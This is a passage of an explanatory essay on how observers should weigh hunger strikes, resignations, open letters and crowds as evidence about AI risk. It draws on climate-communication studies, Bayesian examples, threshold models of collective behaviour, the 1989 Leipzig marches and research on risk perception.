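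Enthusiastic ambassadors may be more likely both to buy panels and to recruit hard. To separate the effect of buying from that of enthusiasm, the researchers looked at the ambassadors' roofs. An ambassador with a shaded roof couldn't buy panels, however keen, and shade has little to do with enthusiasm. Using only the differences in buying that came from the roofs, the researchers estimated that an ambassador's own purchase led to about 27 extra installations in the town. The estimate is rough because there were so few towns, and anything from 10 to 45 is plausible.

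They then ran survey experiments to find out why buying panels helped. People who read about an ambassador with panels rated their willingness to buy some at 5.1 on a seven-point scale, compared with 4.0 for people who read about an ambassador without them. In a second experiment, participants also learned what the ambassador had said in private. The score was 4.9 when the ambassador hadn't bought panels but privately believed in them, and 2.5 when the ambassador had bought them but privately doubted them. People responded mostly to what they thought the ambassador believed, and the purchase worked mainly as evidence of that belief.

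People find a speaker less credible when the speaker's behavior contradicts the message. Attari, Krantz and Weber (2016), in *Statements about climate researchers' carbon footprints affect their credibility*, asked people to rate a climate researcher who advised them to use less energy. On a scale from −1 to +1, a researcher who used little energy at home scored 0.55 for credibility, and one who used a lot scored 0.00. Part of this gap is built into the measure, since one of its six items is whether the researcher's behavior is consistent with the advice.

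In *Climate change communicators' carbon footprints affect their audience's policy support* (2019), the same three researchers repeated the test with 3,646 people, and this time the fictional researcher also recommended a policy. High energy use again lowered the fictional researcher's credibility, by 22 percent of the length of the scale. It lowered support for most of the policies by only about 5 percent of the length of the support scale.

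Observers don't necessarily judge a sacrifice by how much good it does. Behavioral Scientist's *No One's Perfect* reports that study participants cared more about a researcher's energy use at home than about flying, although flying adds much more to a researcher's carbon footprint. This may be because people excuse flying as part of the job. People also forgive researchers who change their habits. Attari and colleagues found that a researcher who had cut down from high energy use was about as credible as one with a low footprint.

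### Hunger strikes, resignations and a letter

In 2025 a few people went on hunger strike outside AI companies' offices. Michaël Trazzi, a former AI researcher, fasted outside Google DeepMind's London office to demand a freeze on AI development, according to Financial Express (2026). Guido Reichstadter fasted outside Anthropic's San Francisco office for about a month. There are easier ways to get attention, so the strikes are good evidence that the strikers meant what they said.

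Someone who eats a mushroom he believes is safe will be poisoned if he is wrong, but a hunger striker suffers just as much whether AI is dangerous or harmless. His suffering therefore shows how strongly he feels, not how carefully he has checked his belief. Someone who stops saving for retirement because he expects AI to kill everyone within ten years is more like the mushroom eater, since he will be poor if he is wrong. An observer may also decide that a person willing to starve himself is prone to extreme beliefs, and so trust his judgment less even while finding him more sincere.

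Some people give up more than others by resigning. Geoffrey Hinton, a pioneer of modern AI, left Google in May 2023 and said he wanted to speak freely about the dangers of AI. He was 75, so he gave up less of his career than a younger researcher would have. Jan Leike, who co-led an OpenAI team working on how to control future AI systems, resigned in May 2024, complained publicly that OpenAI was putting products ahead of safety, and joined Anthropic the same month. His move to another AI company is good evidence that he objected to how OpenAI was run, but weaker evidence of how dangerous he thinks AI is.

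Insiders have an advantage over most hunger strikers because they may have seen unreleased systems and internal decisions. If audiences treat insiders as they treated the reformed climate researcher, having helped to build AI won't count against them much once they have left.

On July 28, 2026, more than 1,100 employees of AI companies published an open letter, "Pacing the Frontier", asking the US government to back an international effort to develop tools for deliberately pacing automated AI development. Signing a letter takes minutes, and a company can't easily punish hundreds of its staff, so the signers risked much less than someone who resigns. The 2023 statement signed by the heads of three leading companies had lowered that risk further.

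The letter is more credible than the small sacrifice of signing it suggests, because the signers were asking for a way to slow down the work that pays them. Some executives may warn that their product is dangerously powerful in order to advertise it, but that would be a strange reason for engineers to ask the government to help slow their work. The number of signers is also evidence, and it is stronger if they made up their minds independently.

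### What a hunger strike is worth as evidence

Bayes' rule says how far a piece of evidence should change someone's mind. In its odds form, it is

odds after the evidence = odds before × likelihood ratio

where the likelihood ratio is the probability of seeing the evidence if the claim is true, divided by the probability of seeing it if the claim is false.

Imagine Nadia hears an acquaintance, Tom, say that AI will probably kill everyone. She thinks there's a 50 percent chance he really believes it, which is odds of 1 to 1. Then Tom goes on hunger strike. Suppose 1 in 1,000 people who say such things sincerely would do that, and 1 in 20,000 people who say them insincerely. A hunger strike is therefore 20 times as likely if Tom is sincere, so the odds rise to 20 to 1, and Nadia should be about 95 percent sure that he is.

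The strike tells her much less about whether AI will in fact kill everyone. It bears on that only by showing what Tom believes, and people have sincerely feared many things that turned out to be harmless. Still, sincere alarm should be somewhat more common if the danger is real, because there will be better arguments for it. Suppose that 60 percent of the people who talk like Tom are sincere if the danger is real, and 50 percent if it isn't. The probability that Tom goes on hunger strike is then

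- if the danger is real: 0.6 × 1/1,000 + 0.4 × 1/20,000 = 0.00062
- if it isn't: 0.5 × 1/1,000 + 0.5 × 1/20,000 = 0.000525

The likelihood ratio is about 1.18. *Artificial General Intelligence, Existential Risk, and Human Risk Perception* (Mandel, 2023) describes a forecasting study that Nadia could use for her starting estimate. The median AI expert in the study put the chance of human extinction from AI by 2100 at 3 percent. If Nadia started there, Tom's hunger strike should raise her estimate to about 3.5 percent. The median among the study's "superforecasters", people with excellent records of predicting other events, was 0.38 percent. If she started from that figure, she should end up at about 0.45 percent. These forecasts are more than three years old, but the strike would have a similarly small effect if she started from a newer one.

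A longer or more painful strike would hardly help. Even if Tom proved beyond doubt that he was sincere, the likelihood ratio for the danger would be only 0.6 ÷ 0.5, or 1.2. It would matter much more if Tom were well informed. Suppose he runs safety tests at an AI company, and 80 percent of the people in his position who talk like this are sincere if the danger is real, but only 20 percent if it isn't. The same hunger strike would then have a likelihood ratio of about 3.4, and Nadia's estimate should rise from 3 percent to about 9 percent.

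Apart from the forecasts, these numbers are invented, and someone who thinks alarm tracks real danger more closely should use a higher ratio. But the example overstates the evidence most people get from a hunger strike, because Nadia already knew Tom. Most people hear about a striker because journalists picked out one of the very few people in the world on hunger strike over AI. Among billions of people, somebody would probably do this whether or not AI was dangerous, so learning that somebody has done it is weaker evidence than learning that Tom has.

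### "If they believed it, they would do more"

Some skeptics reason in the other direction, from what alarmed people fail to do:

1. Anyone who really believed that AI might kill everyone would take drastic action.
2. Most people who warn about AI don't take drastic action.
3. So most of them don't really believe it.
4. So the danger probably isn't real.

The first premise leaves out whether drastic action would work. Someone who puts the risk at 10 percent might think that going on hunger strike would lower it by one in a billion, which is too little to justify the strike for their own sake. An altruist might disagree, since a one-in-a-billion chance of saving eight billion people saves eight lives on average. But many people know that giving a few thousand dollars to the right charity can save a child from dying of malaria, and they keep the money without anyone concluding that they don't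 believe in malaria. People may also hold back from drastic action because they think it is wrong or expect it to turn the public against them.

Most people who warn about AI do nothing drastic about it, but some have gone on hunger strike or left well-paid jobs. Anyone who treats inaction as evidence of insincerity has to count these sacrifices as evidence of sincerity. Skeptics sometimes dismiss the people who make them as unstable. They may be right about these people's judgment, but they are conceding that these people mean what they say.

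For most drastic acts, failing to act is weak evidence of disbelief, because most sincere people wouldn't act either. In Nadia's example, 999 out of 1,000 sincere people don't go on hunger strike. If Tom doesn't go on one, her estimate of the probability that he is sincere should fall from 50 percent to 49.98 percent. She could learn much from his inaction only if he hadn't done something that nearly everyone who shared his fear would do, such as mentioning it to family.

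The argument has more force against people who work at AI companies. Evan Hubinger was working at Anthropic when he gave his warning about extinction, and it's fair to ask why someone with that view would stay. Suppose that half of the employees who sincerely held it would quit, and that a tenth of the others would too. An observer who was 50 percent confident that an employee was sincere should drop to about 36 percent if the employee stays.

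But an employee who expects others to build dangerous AI anyway may think he can do more good by working on safety from the inside. This reasoning is coherent, though an observer should be wary of it because it also justifies keeping a large salary. The more employees it persuades, the less an observer can infer from the fact that one hasn't quit. The public warning is also some evidence that the employee is sincere, since someone who didn't believe it could have kept quiet.

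The last step of the skeptic's argument is the weakest. If Nadia learned that Tom was a complete fraud, the likelihood ratio for the danger would be 0.4 ÷ 0.5, or 0.8, and her estimate should fall only from 3 percent to 2.4 percent. The argument can still persuade the public, because people do think less of a speaker who doesn't follow his own advice, as the carbon footprint studies found.

### Speaking without embarrassment

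Nate Soares, the president of the Machine Intelligence Research Institute, thinks that a speaker's manner also affects whether people take the danger seriously. In his 2025 essay *A case for courage, when speaking of AI danger*, he argues that listeners tend to treat the belief that AI could kill everyone as shameful if the speaker seems ashamed of it. They are more likely to take the danger seriously when the speaker talks about it as an obvious and serious problem.

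Soares's evidence is mostly anecdotal. At a dinner with an elected official, he encouraged the other guests to say what they really feared. The boldest fear they voiced was that AI might help Iran with nuclear material. The official had much bigger worries, including that superintelligent AI could wipe out humanity, perhaps starting within three years. Soares also cites the advance praise from former national security officials for *If Anyone Builds It, Everyone Dies*, the blunt book he wrote with Yudkowsky.

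The dinner is a good example of pluralistic ignorance, since the guests had underestimated how worried the official was. But it doesn't show that bold speech persuades people, because the official was already worried. The praise for the book is selective, since publishers don't print the opinions of unimpressed readers.

Soares recommends speaking without shame, not displaying fear, so the experiments on emotion don't count against him. Andrews and colleagues found that people preferred a speaker who stated a concern plainly, which is close to what he advises. The solar panel experiments support him indirectly. People responded to what they thought the ambassador privately believed, and a speaker who sounds embarrassed may seem to doubt his own claim. But unlike a hunger strike, an unembarrassed manner requires almost no sacrifice. A salesman can learn it as easily as a scientist can, and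 if every campaigner took Soares's advice, listeners would have less reason to treat that manner as a sign of sincerity.

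## What a crowd reveals about how many people are worried

Nadia can learn something about Tom from his hunger strike, but not how many other people share his fear. She might learn that from a crowd. If she has been keeping quiet about her own worry because she thinks she is unusual, seeing the crowd could make her more willing to speak.

This only works if she was wrong beforehand about how many other people were worried. A perception gap is the difference between the number of people who hold a view and other people's estimate of that number. Researchers have studied this gap closely for climate change.

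### What Americans think other Americans think

In *Americans experience a false social reality by underestimating popular climate policy support*, Sparkman, Geiger and Weber (2022) asked 6,119 American adults in the spring of 2021 to guess what share of the country was worried about climate change and what share supported various policies. They compared the guesses with polls that Yale University's climate program published that year.

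| View | Americans who held it | Average guess |
|---|---|---|
| At least somewhat worried about climate change | 66% | 43% |
| For a carbon tax that pays for cuts in other taxes | 67% | 37% |
| For wind and solar power on public land | 80% | 43% |
| For a Green New Deal | 66% | 38% |

Between 79 and 88 percent of people guessed too low, depending on the question. Most people held these views, but the average person thought that most others didn't, an error known as pluralistic ignorance. People in every state made it, and they were no better at guessing about their own state than about the country. People with a doctorate were off by 27 points, barely better than the 28 points for people who had left school without a diploma.

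Sparkman and colleagues also looked at whether protests narrow the gap, counting 1,046 environmental protests of at least 100 people over about five years. After adjusting for each state's politics and the respondents' own, they estimated that people were off by 25.9 points in the states with the most protests per person and 28.3 points in the states with the fewest. This correlation can't show that the protests caused the difference. Even if they did, they reduced the error by less than a tenth.

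### Guesses that drift toward the middle

Kevin Tiede and two colleagues at the University of Erfurt have a less dramatic explanation for much of the gap. People with only a vague idea of a percentage tend to guess something in the middle, so they underestimate large majorities and overestimate small minorities, whatever the subject. The team's preprint, *Rethinking pluralistic ignorance*, covers five experiments with 5,081 people in all and reports both kinds of error. *Correcting climate 'misperceptions' may not boost climate action* (Milligan, 2026) gives the figures from one experiment. Thirty-seven percent of participants said they would donate 1 percent of their household income to the conservation charity WWF, but only 4 percent did so when given the chance. On average, participants guessed that 34 percent had said yes and that 23 percent had donated.

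A drift toward 50 percent can't be the whole story. It could pull a guess about a 66 percent majority down to 55, but it would never pull the guess past 50 and down to 43. It also wouldn't pull 37 percent down to 34. But the numbers make more sense if people drift toward something lower than 50. Suppose that each guess is a mixture of the truth and some default figure that people fall back on:

guess = w × truth + (1 − w) × default

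The two WWF results fit this formula if w is one-third and the default is about 32.5 percent. For a view that 66 percent of people hold, the formula then predicts an average guess of 44 percent, and Sparkman and colleagues found 43 percent for worry about climate change. The close match may be luck, because the formula is based on only two numbers from a survey about donations. For the three policies in the table, it predicts guesses of 44 to 48 percent, but the actual guesses were 37 to 43 percent, so something else probably lowered them. Sparkman and colleagues suggest that people may have been remembering how opinion used to be, because Congress had not yet passed a major climate law that would show them it had changed.

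The explanation matters because a figure that someone makes up for a researcher may have no effect on their life. Nadia may never think about what percentage of the country worries about AI until somebody asks her. She more likely keeps quiet because of the four people she eats dinner with.

People who are worried tend to think that others are too. Psychologists call this the false consensus effect, and *Misperceptions of climate attitudes among farmers and the general public* (2026), a survey of 467 Irish farmers and 1,200 other people, found that it was larger than the general tendency to underestimate everyone's worry. This counts against the idea that a march gets people to show alarm they had been hiding, because the people who most underestimate how many others are worried tend not to be worried themselves.

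### Whether correcting the gap changes behavior

In two of the Erfurt experiments, the researchers told some participants that 68 percent of people were willing to donate 1 percent of their income. These participants said they were more willing to donate. Others learned that only 4 percent had actually donated, and they were no more willing than people who had learned nothing. Neither message had any clear effect on how many people gave money.

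One percent of household income is a lot to ask people to donate because of one sentence in a survey, and a small effect is hard to detect when so few people donate. Tiede thinks more people might have acted if they had had more time and a choice of charity. Mauro Bertolotti, a social psychologist who wasn't involved, told Milligan he was skeptical of measures this simplified.

Correcting the gap may have more effect on opinions. Mildenberger and Tingley, in *Beliefs about Climate Beliefs*, found in an experiment that people became more supportive of climate policies after updating their beliefs about what others thought. The two findings are compatible, because supporting a policy in a survey requires no sacrifice. A person who learns that most of the country agrees with her may express more support without becoming more willing to give something up.

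A crowd might still influence people when a statistic doesn't. Madalina Vlasceanu of Stanford University, another outside researcher Milligan interviewed, thinks visible behavior such as protesting may influence others more than private behavior such as donating. At a march, Nadia would see people who have given up an afternoon rather than just answered a pollster. The marchers can also see each other, so it becomes common knowledge among them that they aren't alone. This is a reasonable guess, but the Erfurt experiments didn't test it because they used numbers on a screen.

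### Whether there is a gap for AI

*Underestimation of Others' Attitudes Toward AI* (2026), in the *Journal of Applied Social Psychology*, comes closest of any study to measuring a perception gap among AI's users, and it found the reverse of hidden worry. In a survey of 309 people and three laboratory experiments with about 250 people each, participants consistently thought that others were less positive about AI than they really were. This made participants less inclined to use AI, and part of the reason seems to be that it made AI seem riskier. That supports the idea that people judge the danger of AI partly by how they think others feel about it.

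At work the error may be the opposite. Lovich, Meier and Taylor, writing for the consulting firm BCG, surveyed 1,400 employees in the United States. Seventy-six percent of executives said their employees felt enthusiastic about adopting AI, but only 31 percent of non-managers did. Staff may well hide their doubts from their bosses. But the two figures measure different things. An executive who says employees are enthusiastic might mean 60 percent of them, so the survey can't show how large the misjudgment is.

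Researchers who build language software seem to have judged their colleagues' views on AI risk fairly accurately, at least in 2022. For *What Do NLP Researchers Believe?* (2022), Michael, Holtzman and colleagues asked 327 of them for their own opinions and their guesses about everyone else's. Fifty-eight percent thought that understanding artificial general intelligence and its risks should be a priority for the field, and the average guess was close to that. Forty-one percent wanted governments to regulate the field's systems, and the average guess was again about right, although almost a third of respondents guessed under 20 percent.

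The same researchers greatly overestimated how many of their colleagues believed in scaling. Only 17 percent believed that scaling up existing methods would solve practically any important problem in their field, but the average guess was 47 percent. Michael and colleagues suggest that the public debate about scaling had misrepresented what most researchers thought. So a vocal minority can seem like half of a profession. The accurate guesses about AI risk are less impressive than they seem, because 41 and 58 percent are close to the middle, where vague guesses tend to fall anyway. The sample also included only about 5 percent of eligible researchers and predates ChatGPT.

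No published survey seems to ask the general public both whether they worry about AI and how many others they think do. The formula from the WWF figures gives a rough idea of what such a survey would find. In September 2026, Quinnipiac found that 73 percent of Americans were concerned that AI could threaten human survival. If people guess about AI as they guessed about donations, they would put that figure at 46 percent. They would also guess that 31 percent of voters think extinction likely, close to the 27 percent The Argument found, and that 24 percent name AI as a top issue, far above the 6 percent it found.

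If this survey found that Americans underestimate each other's concern by 27 points, that would therefore not be enough to show that the country is secretly alarmed, because a gap of that size might reflect only how people guess percentages. The average guess would have to be well below 46 percent to show that there is something special about AI.

### Why a small crowd can hide a lot of worry

Even if worried people knew exactly how many others were worried, they might still not join a march, because many would come only if enough others did. The sociologist Mark Granovetter modeled riots this way in *Threshold Models of Collective Behavior* (1978), and the five people in the smoky room were a small example of the same pattern.

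A person's threshold is how many others must have joined a riot before they will. Granovetter imagines 100 people in a square. One has a threshold of 0 and will riot alone, another has a threshold of 1, another 2, and so on up to 99. The first person breaks a window, so the second joins in. Those two are enough for the third to join, and soon all 100 are rioting.

If someone with a threshold of 2 replaces the person with a threshold of 1, the first person still breaks a window, but everybody else is waiting for at least two rioters, so nothing more happens. Ninety-nine of the 100 people have the same thresholds in both crowds, yet a newspaper would describe the first crowd as radicals and the second as respectable citizens watching a lone troublemaker.

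The general rule is short. Let r(t) be the share of the crowd that has joined by step t, and F(x) the share whose threshold is x or lower. Then

r(t + 1) = F(r(t))

and the riot stops growing when F(r) = r. Granovetter also considers thresholds that follow a bell curve with an average of 25. If the standard deviation is 12, the equation gives a riot that stalls at about 4 percent of the crowd. If it is 13, practically everyone joins. The average person is equally willing in both cases. The second crowd just has a few more people who are willing to go early.

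Real crowds may be less fragile. Granovetter's article didn't test the model on a real crowd, and the people in the model follow their thresholds perfectly. In *Threshold Models of Collective Behavior II*, Macy and Evtushenko (2020) let people sometimes join a little early or drop out. At one level of this randomness, someone with a threshold of 2 has a 45 percent chance of joining after seeing only one rioter. A gap of one person then rarely stops a riot, and the results become much more predictable. A group with nobody willing to start can also get going by accident, more easily if the group is large. But Macy and Evtushenko agree with Granovetter's main point, that a crowd can get stuck at a size that doesn't reflect what its members want.

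A small march against AI companies is poor evidence that the public is calm, because thousands of people may have been willing to come if a few hundred more had. But campaigners can't assume this hidden support exists, since a small march is also what we would see if hardly anybody cared. An observer needs other evidence, such as an anonymous poll, to tell the two cases apart.

### People who hide what they think

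In Granovetter's model, people who stay at home needn't be hiding anything. The economist Timur Kuran (1989) adds in *Sparks and prairie fires* that people who have come to dislike their government tend to hide it while the opposition looks weak. Each person who pretends to be content makes the opposition look weaker to everyone else. The government can therefore seem secure until some minor event makes the opposition look slightly larger. A few people then stop pretending, which encourages a few more, and the government quickly loses most of its apparent support.

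If Kuran is right, such revolutions are hard to foresee because people are concealing the information needed to predict them. Concealment also makes the theory hard to test, since after a revolution almost everyone says they had always hated the old government, including some who are again hiding what they think.

Most people who worry about AI have little reason to hide it, because they face no serious punishment for saying so. Kuran's account fits better where speaking openly is risky, for example at an AI company whose staff depend on their employer for shares and references, or in a legislature whose members expect the industry to fund their opponents. A large difference between what these people say anonymously and what they say under their own names would be a sign that they are hiding their worry. The "Pacing the Frontier" letter suggests that if AI company employees had been doing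 so, many have stopped.

### What the Leipzig marches revealed

East Germany in 1989 is the standard example of hidden opinions becoming public. The police state had crushed a revolt of 500,000 people in 1953, and mass demonstrations were unheard of for the next 36 years. On September 4, 1989, around 1,200 people gathered at St. Nicholas Church in Leipzig, according to Deutschlandmuseum's *The SED hates Mondays!*. From September 25, Leipzigers marched on thirteen Mondays in a row. Susanne Lohmann's *Why Did the East Germans Rebel?* (1997) puts peak turnout at more than 300,000 on November 6, three days before the Berlin Wall fell.

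Lohmann, a political scientist, had earlier analyzed 42 Leipzig demonstrations between 1989 and 1991 in *The Dynamics of Informational Cascades*. She treats turnout as information about how bad the regime was. Each East German knew how the state had treated them and perhaps their friends, but nobody could add up everyone's experiences because the newspapers wouldn't print them. When people marched, they revealed a little of what they knew, and those who had stayed at home could revise their opinion of the regime and decide whether to come the following week.

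In her model, how much people learn from a crowd depends on how turnout compares with what they expected and on who comes. People discount extremists, who would have marched anyway.

Imagine a town with 200 committed dissidents, who march every week whatever happens, and 1,000 moderates, who march only if the police have mistreated them personally. If the government is brutal, the police have mistreated 300 moderates; if it is merely incompetent, they have mistreated 100. People in the town can then expect 500 marchers under a brutal government and 300 under an incompetent one.

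If 300 people march, the town should conclude that the government is probably not brutal, even if the square looks full, but if 500 march, it should conclude that the government probably is. If the dissidents enlarge the crowd with 200 friends from the next town, and everybody can see who they are, the townspeople learn nothing more about their own police. But the trick works if nobody can tell that the extra 200 are dissidents, which is one reason governments like to blame outside agitators.

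A movement can also collapse after an enormous march, because people compare turnout with what they expected. If 100,000 people come one week and everyone expects 200,000 the next, a crowd of 120,000 is a disappointment. Organizers take this risk when they predict a huge turnout to attract people.

The model is harder to apply when nobody knows what to expect. In her 1997 essay, Lohmann constructs an example in which ten people could overthrow a government if at least three of them marched. Each would gain 1 from a change of government, and each has a different private cost of marching between 0 and 1. Each marches if the chance of being the one who tips the balance is greater than that cost. There are three stable outcomes, in which everybody's expectations turn out to be correct. Either nobody marches, or each person marches with a probability of 3.6 percent, or that probability is 28 percent.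 The same ten people, with the same grievances, could therefore produce no marchers or about three. An onlooker who didn't know which pattern they were following could learn little from the turnout.

Lohmann uses the example to argue against the sociologist Karl-Dieter Opp, who thought East Germans marched because they overestimated their own influence. Opp and two colleagues had surveyed 1,300 Leipzigers in late 1990, and many said they had believed their own participation made a difference. Lohmann replies that people can have good reason to march without overestimating their influence. She also distrusts the survey because the respondents already knew the protests had succeeded, and they might have remembered their beliefs differently if the revolution had failed.

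The Leipzig marches are consistent with her account, but other things changed that fall too. Thousands of East Germans were leaving through Hungary, and Moscow showed no sign of sending tanks as it had in 1953. People may have marched in November because it had become safer, rather than because they had learned from the October marches how bad the regime was.

Marching against an AI company is also much safer than marching in Leipzig was in September 1989, so each marcher reveals less, but still more than a social media post does. In Barbera's later model of revolutions, a protest signals how many people are willing to act because joining one takes effort or risk, while online messages may fail to show this. Lohmann's model suggests that people who have warned about extinction for years reveal little by joining an AI march, since everyone expected them to. A few hundred nurses or Republican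 county officials would reveal more because their presence would be more surprising.

### A thousand people who heard the same podcast

A legislator who wants to know how many voters are worried doesn't need to consider where their worry came from, because a thousand people alarmed by the same podcast still have a thousand votes. Nadia does need to consider the source if she wants to know whether they are right.

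Tom's hunger strike had a likelihood ratio of about 1.18, which hardly changed Nadia's estimate of the danger. A crowd can change it much more, because the ratios multiply if people have reached their conclusions independently. Suppose that seeing one person march is only 1.01 times as likely if the danger is real as if it isn't. One marcher is then almost no evidence, but 1,000 independent marchers have a combined ratio of 1.01 to the power of 1,000, or about 21,000. If Nadia had put the chance of extinction at 3 percent, she should now put it above 99 percent.

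A sensible person wouldn't react to a march like that, because the marchers haven't judged independently. The number of separate investigations behind their views matters far more than the number of marchers. Suppose all 1,000 were persuaded by one podcast. Once Nadia knows that the podcast is persuasive, she should expect its listeners to be alarmed whether or not it is right, so counting them adds almost no evidence. She has learned only that a persuasive case exists. If such a case is 1.2 times as likely to exist when the danger is real as when it isn't, her estimate should rise from 3 to 3.6 percent. If the marchers had instead been persuaded by ten podcasts, each based on a separate investigation, the ratio would be 1.2 to the tenth power, or about 6.2, and her estimate should rise to 16 percent.

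The multiplication also leaves out everyone who looked into the question and stayed at home. Suppose 100,000 people have studied it independently, and 1.1 percent of them would march if the danger were real, compared with 1 percent if it weren't. Nadia should expect 1,100 marchers in the first case and 1,000 in the second. A turnout of 1,000 would then be evidence against the danger, by about 115 to 1, while 1,100 would be evidence for it, by about 130 to 1. The extra hundred people reverse the conclusion, as the turnout did in the town with the brutal or incompetent police. In practice, Nadia has no idea how many people have studied the question or what share of them would march in either case, so she can't draw such strong conclusions from either number.

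Granovetter's model gives Nadia another reason for caution. Only one person in his crowd of 100 acted without waiting for anyone else. The other 99 joined because of the people before them, so an observer who counted each as a separate judge would be badly misled. But in Lohmann's model, the moderates are informative because they each have their own experiences. To find out which model better fits a particular march, Nadia could ask the marchers what first worried them and check whether people in different cities had begun to worry before they heard of each other.

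On this test, the AI marchers' placards about jobs may be better evidence than those about extinction. A translator who has lost half her clients and an illustrator whose commissions have dried up each know something the other doesn't, much as Leipzigers each knew how the state had treated them. Nobody has personal experience of human extinction, and most people who fear it have relied on arguments from a fairly small group of writers and researchers. Those arguments may be correct, but Nadia would learn more about whether they are by reading them than by counting the people they have persuaded.

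## How nuclear power and genetically modified crops came to be seen as dangerous

In the 1970s crowds marched against nuclear power, and in the 1990s activists in Europe tore up fields of genetically modified (GM) crops. Both campaigns seem to have won, since most Americans turned against new reactors and European farmers still grow almost no GM crops. People who want to stop AI development often cite these cases because the public came to fear both technologies more than most specialists did.

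But people might have feared nuclear power and genetically modified crops even without protests. A reactor accident, for example, is frightening on its own. So it helps to know what makes people fear a technology.

### Dread and unfamiliarity

The psychologist Paul Slovic summarized about a decade of research on this question in *Perception of risk* (1987). In the best-known study, he and his colleagues asked four groups to rank 30 activities and technologies from most to least risky. Here are the rankings for four of the 30, with 1 as the riskiest.

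| | League of Women Voters members | Students | Business club members | Risk experts |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Nuclear power | 1 | 1 | 8 | 20 |
| Motor vehicles | 2 | 5 | 3 | 1 |
| Smoking | 4 | 3 | 4 | 2 |
| X-rays | 22 | 17 | 24 | 7 |

The experts' rankings closely followed the number of people each item kills in a year, but the other groups' rankings didn't. League members and students ranked nuclear power as the greatest risk, even though they guessed that it caused fewer deaths in an average year than anything else on the list.

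They were partly thinking of disasters, since they expected nuclear power to cause about a hundred times as many deaths in a very bad year as in an average one. But most of the 30 items, such as smoking and swimming, don't cause disasters, so this couldn't explain the rankings as a whole. The researchers therefore asked all four groups to rate each item on nine other qualities, including whether people choose the risk, whether they can control it and whether scientists understand it. Nuclear power scored at or near the worst end on all of them. The experts' ratings were much like everybody else's, so the experts recognized that reactors were unfamiliar and dreaded but didn't count that as risk.

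Most of these qualities fall into two clusters. Dread covers risks that seem uncontrollable, catastrophic, fatal and involuntary. Unfamiliarity covers risks that are new, hard to observe, slow to show their effects and poorly understood. When Slovic and colleagues rated a longer list of 81 hazards, reactor accidents scored extremely high on dread, and genetic engineering scored near the top on unfamiliarity. How risky people thought a hazard was depended more closely on dread than on unfamiliarity.

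The original groups were small (only 15 experts), and the lay participants all came from one city in Oregon. The two clusters also don't appear for every hazard. *Public health crisis as a stress test* (2026) reports that for half of the disease and vaccine risks in its American surveys, lack of control and involuntary exposure formed a third cluster. Still, catastrophe, death and the feeling of dread consistently clustered together.

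Carbone, Marcatto and colleagues (2025), in *Perceiving Digital Threats and Artificial Intelligence*, asked 300 Italian workers to rate seven digital hazards. Generative AI was the only one to score high on both dread and unfamiliarity, as nuclear power does. Yet the workers rated generative AI and internet browsing as the least risky of the seven, well below malware and identity theft.

This is less surprising than it looks, because the survey defined generative AI as software that produces text, images and video, so the workers were probably thinking of ChatGPT rather than human extinction. Unfamiliarity was also only weakly related to how risky they thought a hazard was. No published study seems to have asked the same questions about extinction from AI, and the answers would be partly predictable, since extinction is by definition fatal, catastrophic and involuntary.

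Mandel points out that the public has usually been much more afraid of a nuclear disaster than experts have. Experts are often calmer than the public about AI too. *Perception Gaps in Risk, Benefit, and Value Between Experts and Public* (2024) found that academic AI experts saw lower risks in AI than ordinary people did. But this doesn't seem to hold for extinction. In the forecasting study that gave Nadia her starting estimate, 912 college graduates put the chance of extinction from AI by 2100 at 2 percent, and the AI experts put it at 3 percent.

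### From an accident to a national fear

Dread and unfamiliarity describe a hazard at one moment. They don't explain how a fear spreads, or what part activists play in spreading it. The usual account comes from Kasperson, Renn and colleagues (1988), in *The Social Amplification of Risk*. Social amplification is the process by which media, groups and institutions make a hazard seem larger or smaller than technical estimates suggest. Their main example is the accident at Three Mile Island in Pennsylvania, where a reactor partly melted down in March 1979. They thought it unlikely that anyone would die from the radiation, but the accident devastated the plant's owner and led to stricter rules for the whole industry. In outline, the process goes like this:

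1. Something happens, such as an accident, a leak or a scientist's report.
2. Scientists, officials, journalists, activist groups and friends pass on the news. Each of them drops some of it, interprets the rest and adds something. Fear tends to grow if there is a lot of coverage, if experts disagree in public, if the story is dramatic, or if it calls up a symbol such as a mushroom cloud. At Three Mile Island, reports that a hydrogen bubble might blow the top off the reactor did all of this at once.
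3. People decide what the news means. They rely on mental shortcuts and on the views of their own group, and they ask what the event says about the future. A train crash can kill dozens without making anyone think that railways are out of control. A small accident at a reactor suggests that the people in charge don't understand it and that worse may follow.
4. People act on their conclusions. They stop buying a product, sell their houses, demand new laws or protest. These reactions are news too, so the process can start again and spread to companies that had nothing to do with the original event.

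A food scare in the 1980s hurt producers outside the country where it began. Switzerland destroyed 200 tons of a famous cheese, Vacherin Mont d'Or, because of bacteria. French producers of the same cheese were delighted at first, but then sales fell by over a quarter worldwide, including their own.

In this account, activist groups pass on the news in step 2, and protests are one of the reactions in step 4. A march can therefore be a cause of public fear, a result of it, or both, and we can't tell which from the framework alone.

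A more basic objection is that the framework fits whatever happens. Society has amplified a risk if the public panics about a small hazard, and "attenuated" one if the public is unconcerned about a large hazard, as it was for decades about radon gas in homes. Kasperson and colleagues admitted in 1988 that they didn't know whether a theory of this kind would ever predict anything. They also wrote that there is no such thing as a "true" risk and a "distorted" one, which makes it hard to say what is being amplified. A fair test would be to score 20 new technologies on drama, symbolism and so on, and record a prediction of which ones the public will fear in ten years.

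### Passing the message on

Psychologists have tested one part of this process, in which one person tells another about a risk. *Bad News Has Wings* (Jagiello and Hills, 2018) used a version of the children's game of telephone. The first person in each of 14 chains read four articles that gave a balanced account of either nuclear power or food additives, then wrote a message for the next person. That person read only the message and wrote a new one, and so on through eight people.

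At each step, more than a third of the statements disappeared and more than four in ten were distorted. The messages also became more negative along the way. Over the whole experiment, 74 percent of the statements about nuclear power were negative, compared with 65 percent for food additives. Participants' own estimates of the risk rose by an average of 13 points on a 100-point scale, and the increase was about the same for both topics.

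The researchers then tried to undo the effect. In a second branch of each chain, the sixth person read the original balanced articles as well as the latest message. This made the sixth message more accurate, but in the nuclear chains it was still much more negative than the first. People who already knew something about the topic changed their minds less.

There were only seven chains for each topic, so the experiment may have missed a small benefit from the balanced articles. The increase in negativity was statistically clear for nuclear power but not for food additives. However, the difference between the two trends wasn't clear, so the experiment is weak evidence that negativity grows faster for dreaded topics. Moussaïd, Brighton and Gaissmaier (2015), in *The amplification of risk in experimental diffusion chains*, found a similar pattern in 15 chains about triclosan, a disputed antibacterial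 chemical. The facts gradually dropped out while the sense of danger grew.

Alarm grew in these chains even though none of the participants were activists. Most were young people taking part for a chance to win a shopping voucher. Growing public alarm about a technology therefore doesn't by itself show that campaigners caused it. But campaigners could still matter a great deal by supplying the first message, because people who received more negative messages also sent more negative ones.

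### Nuclear power

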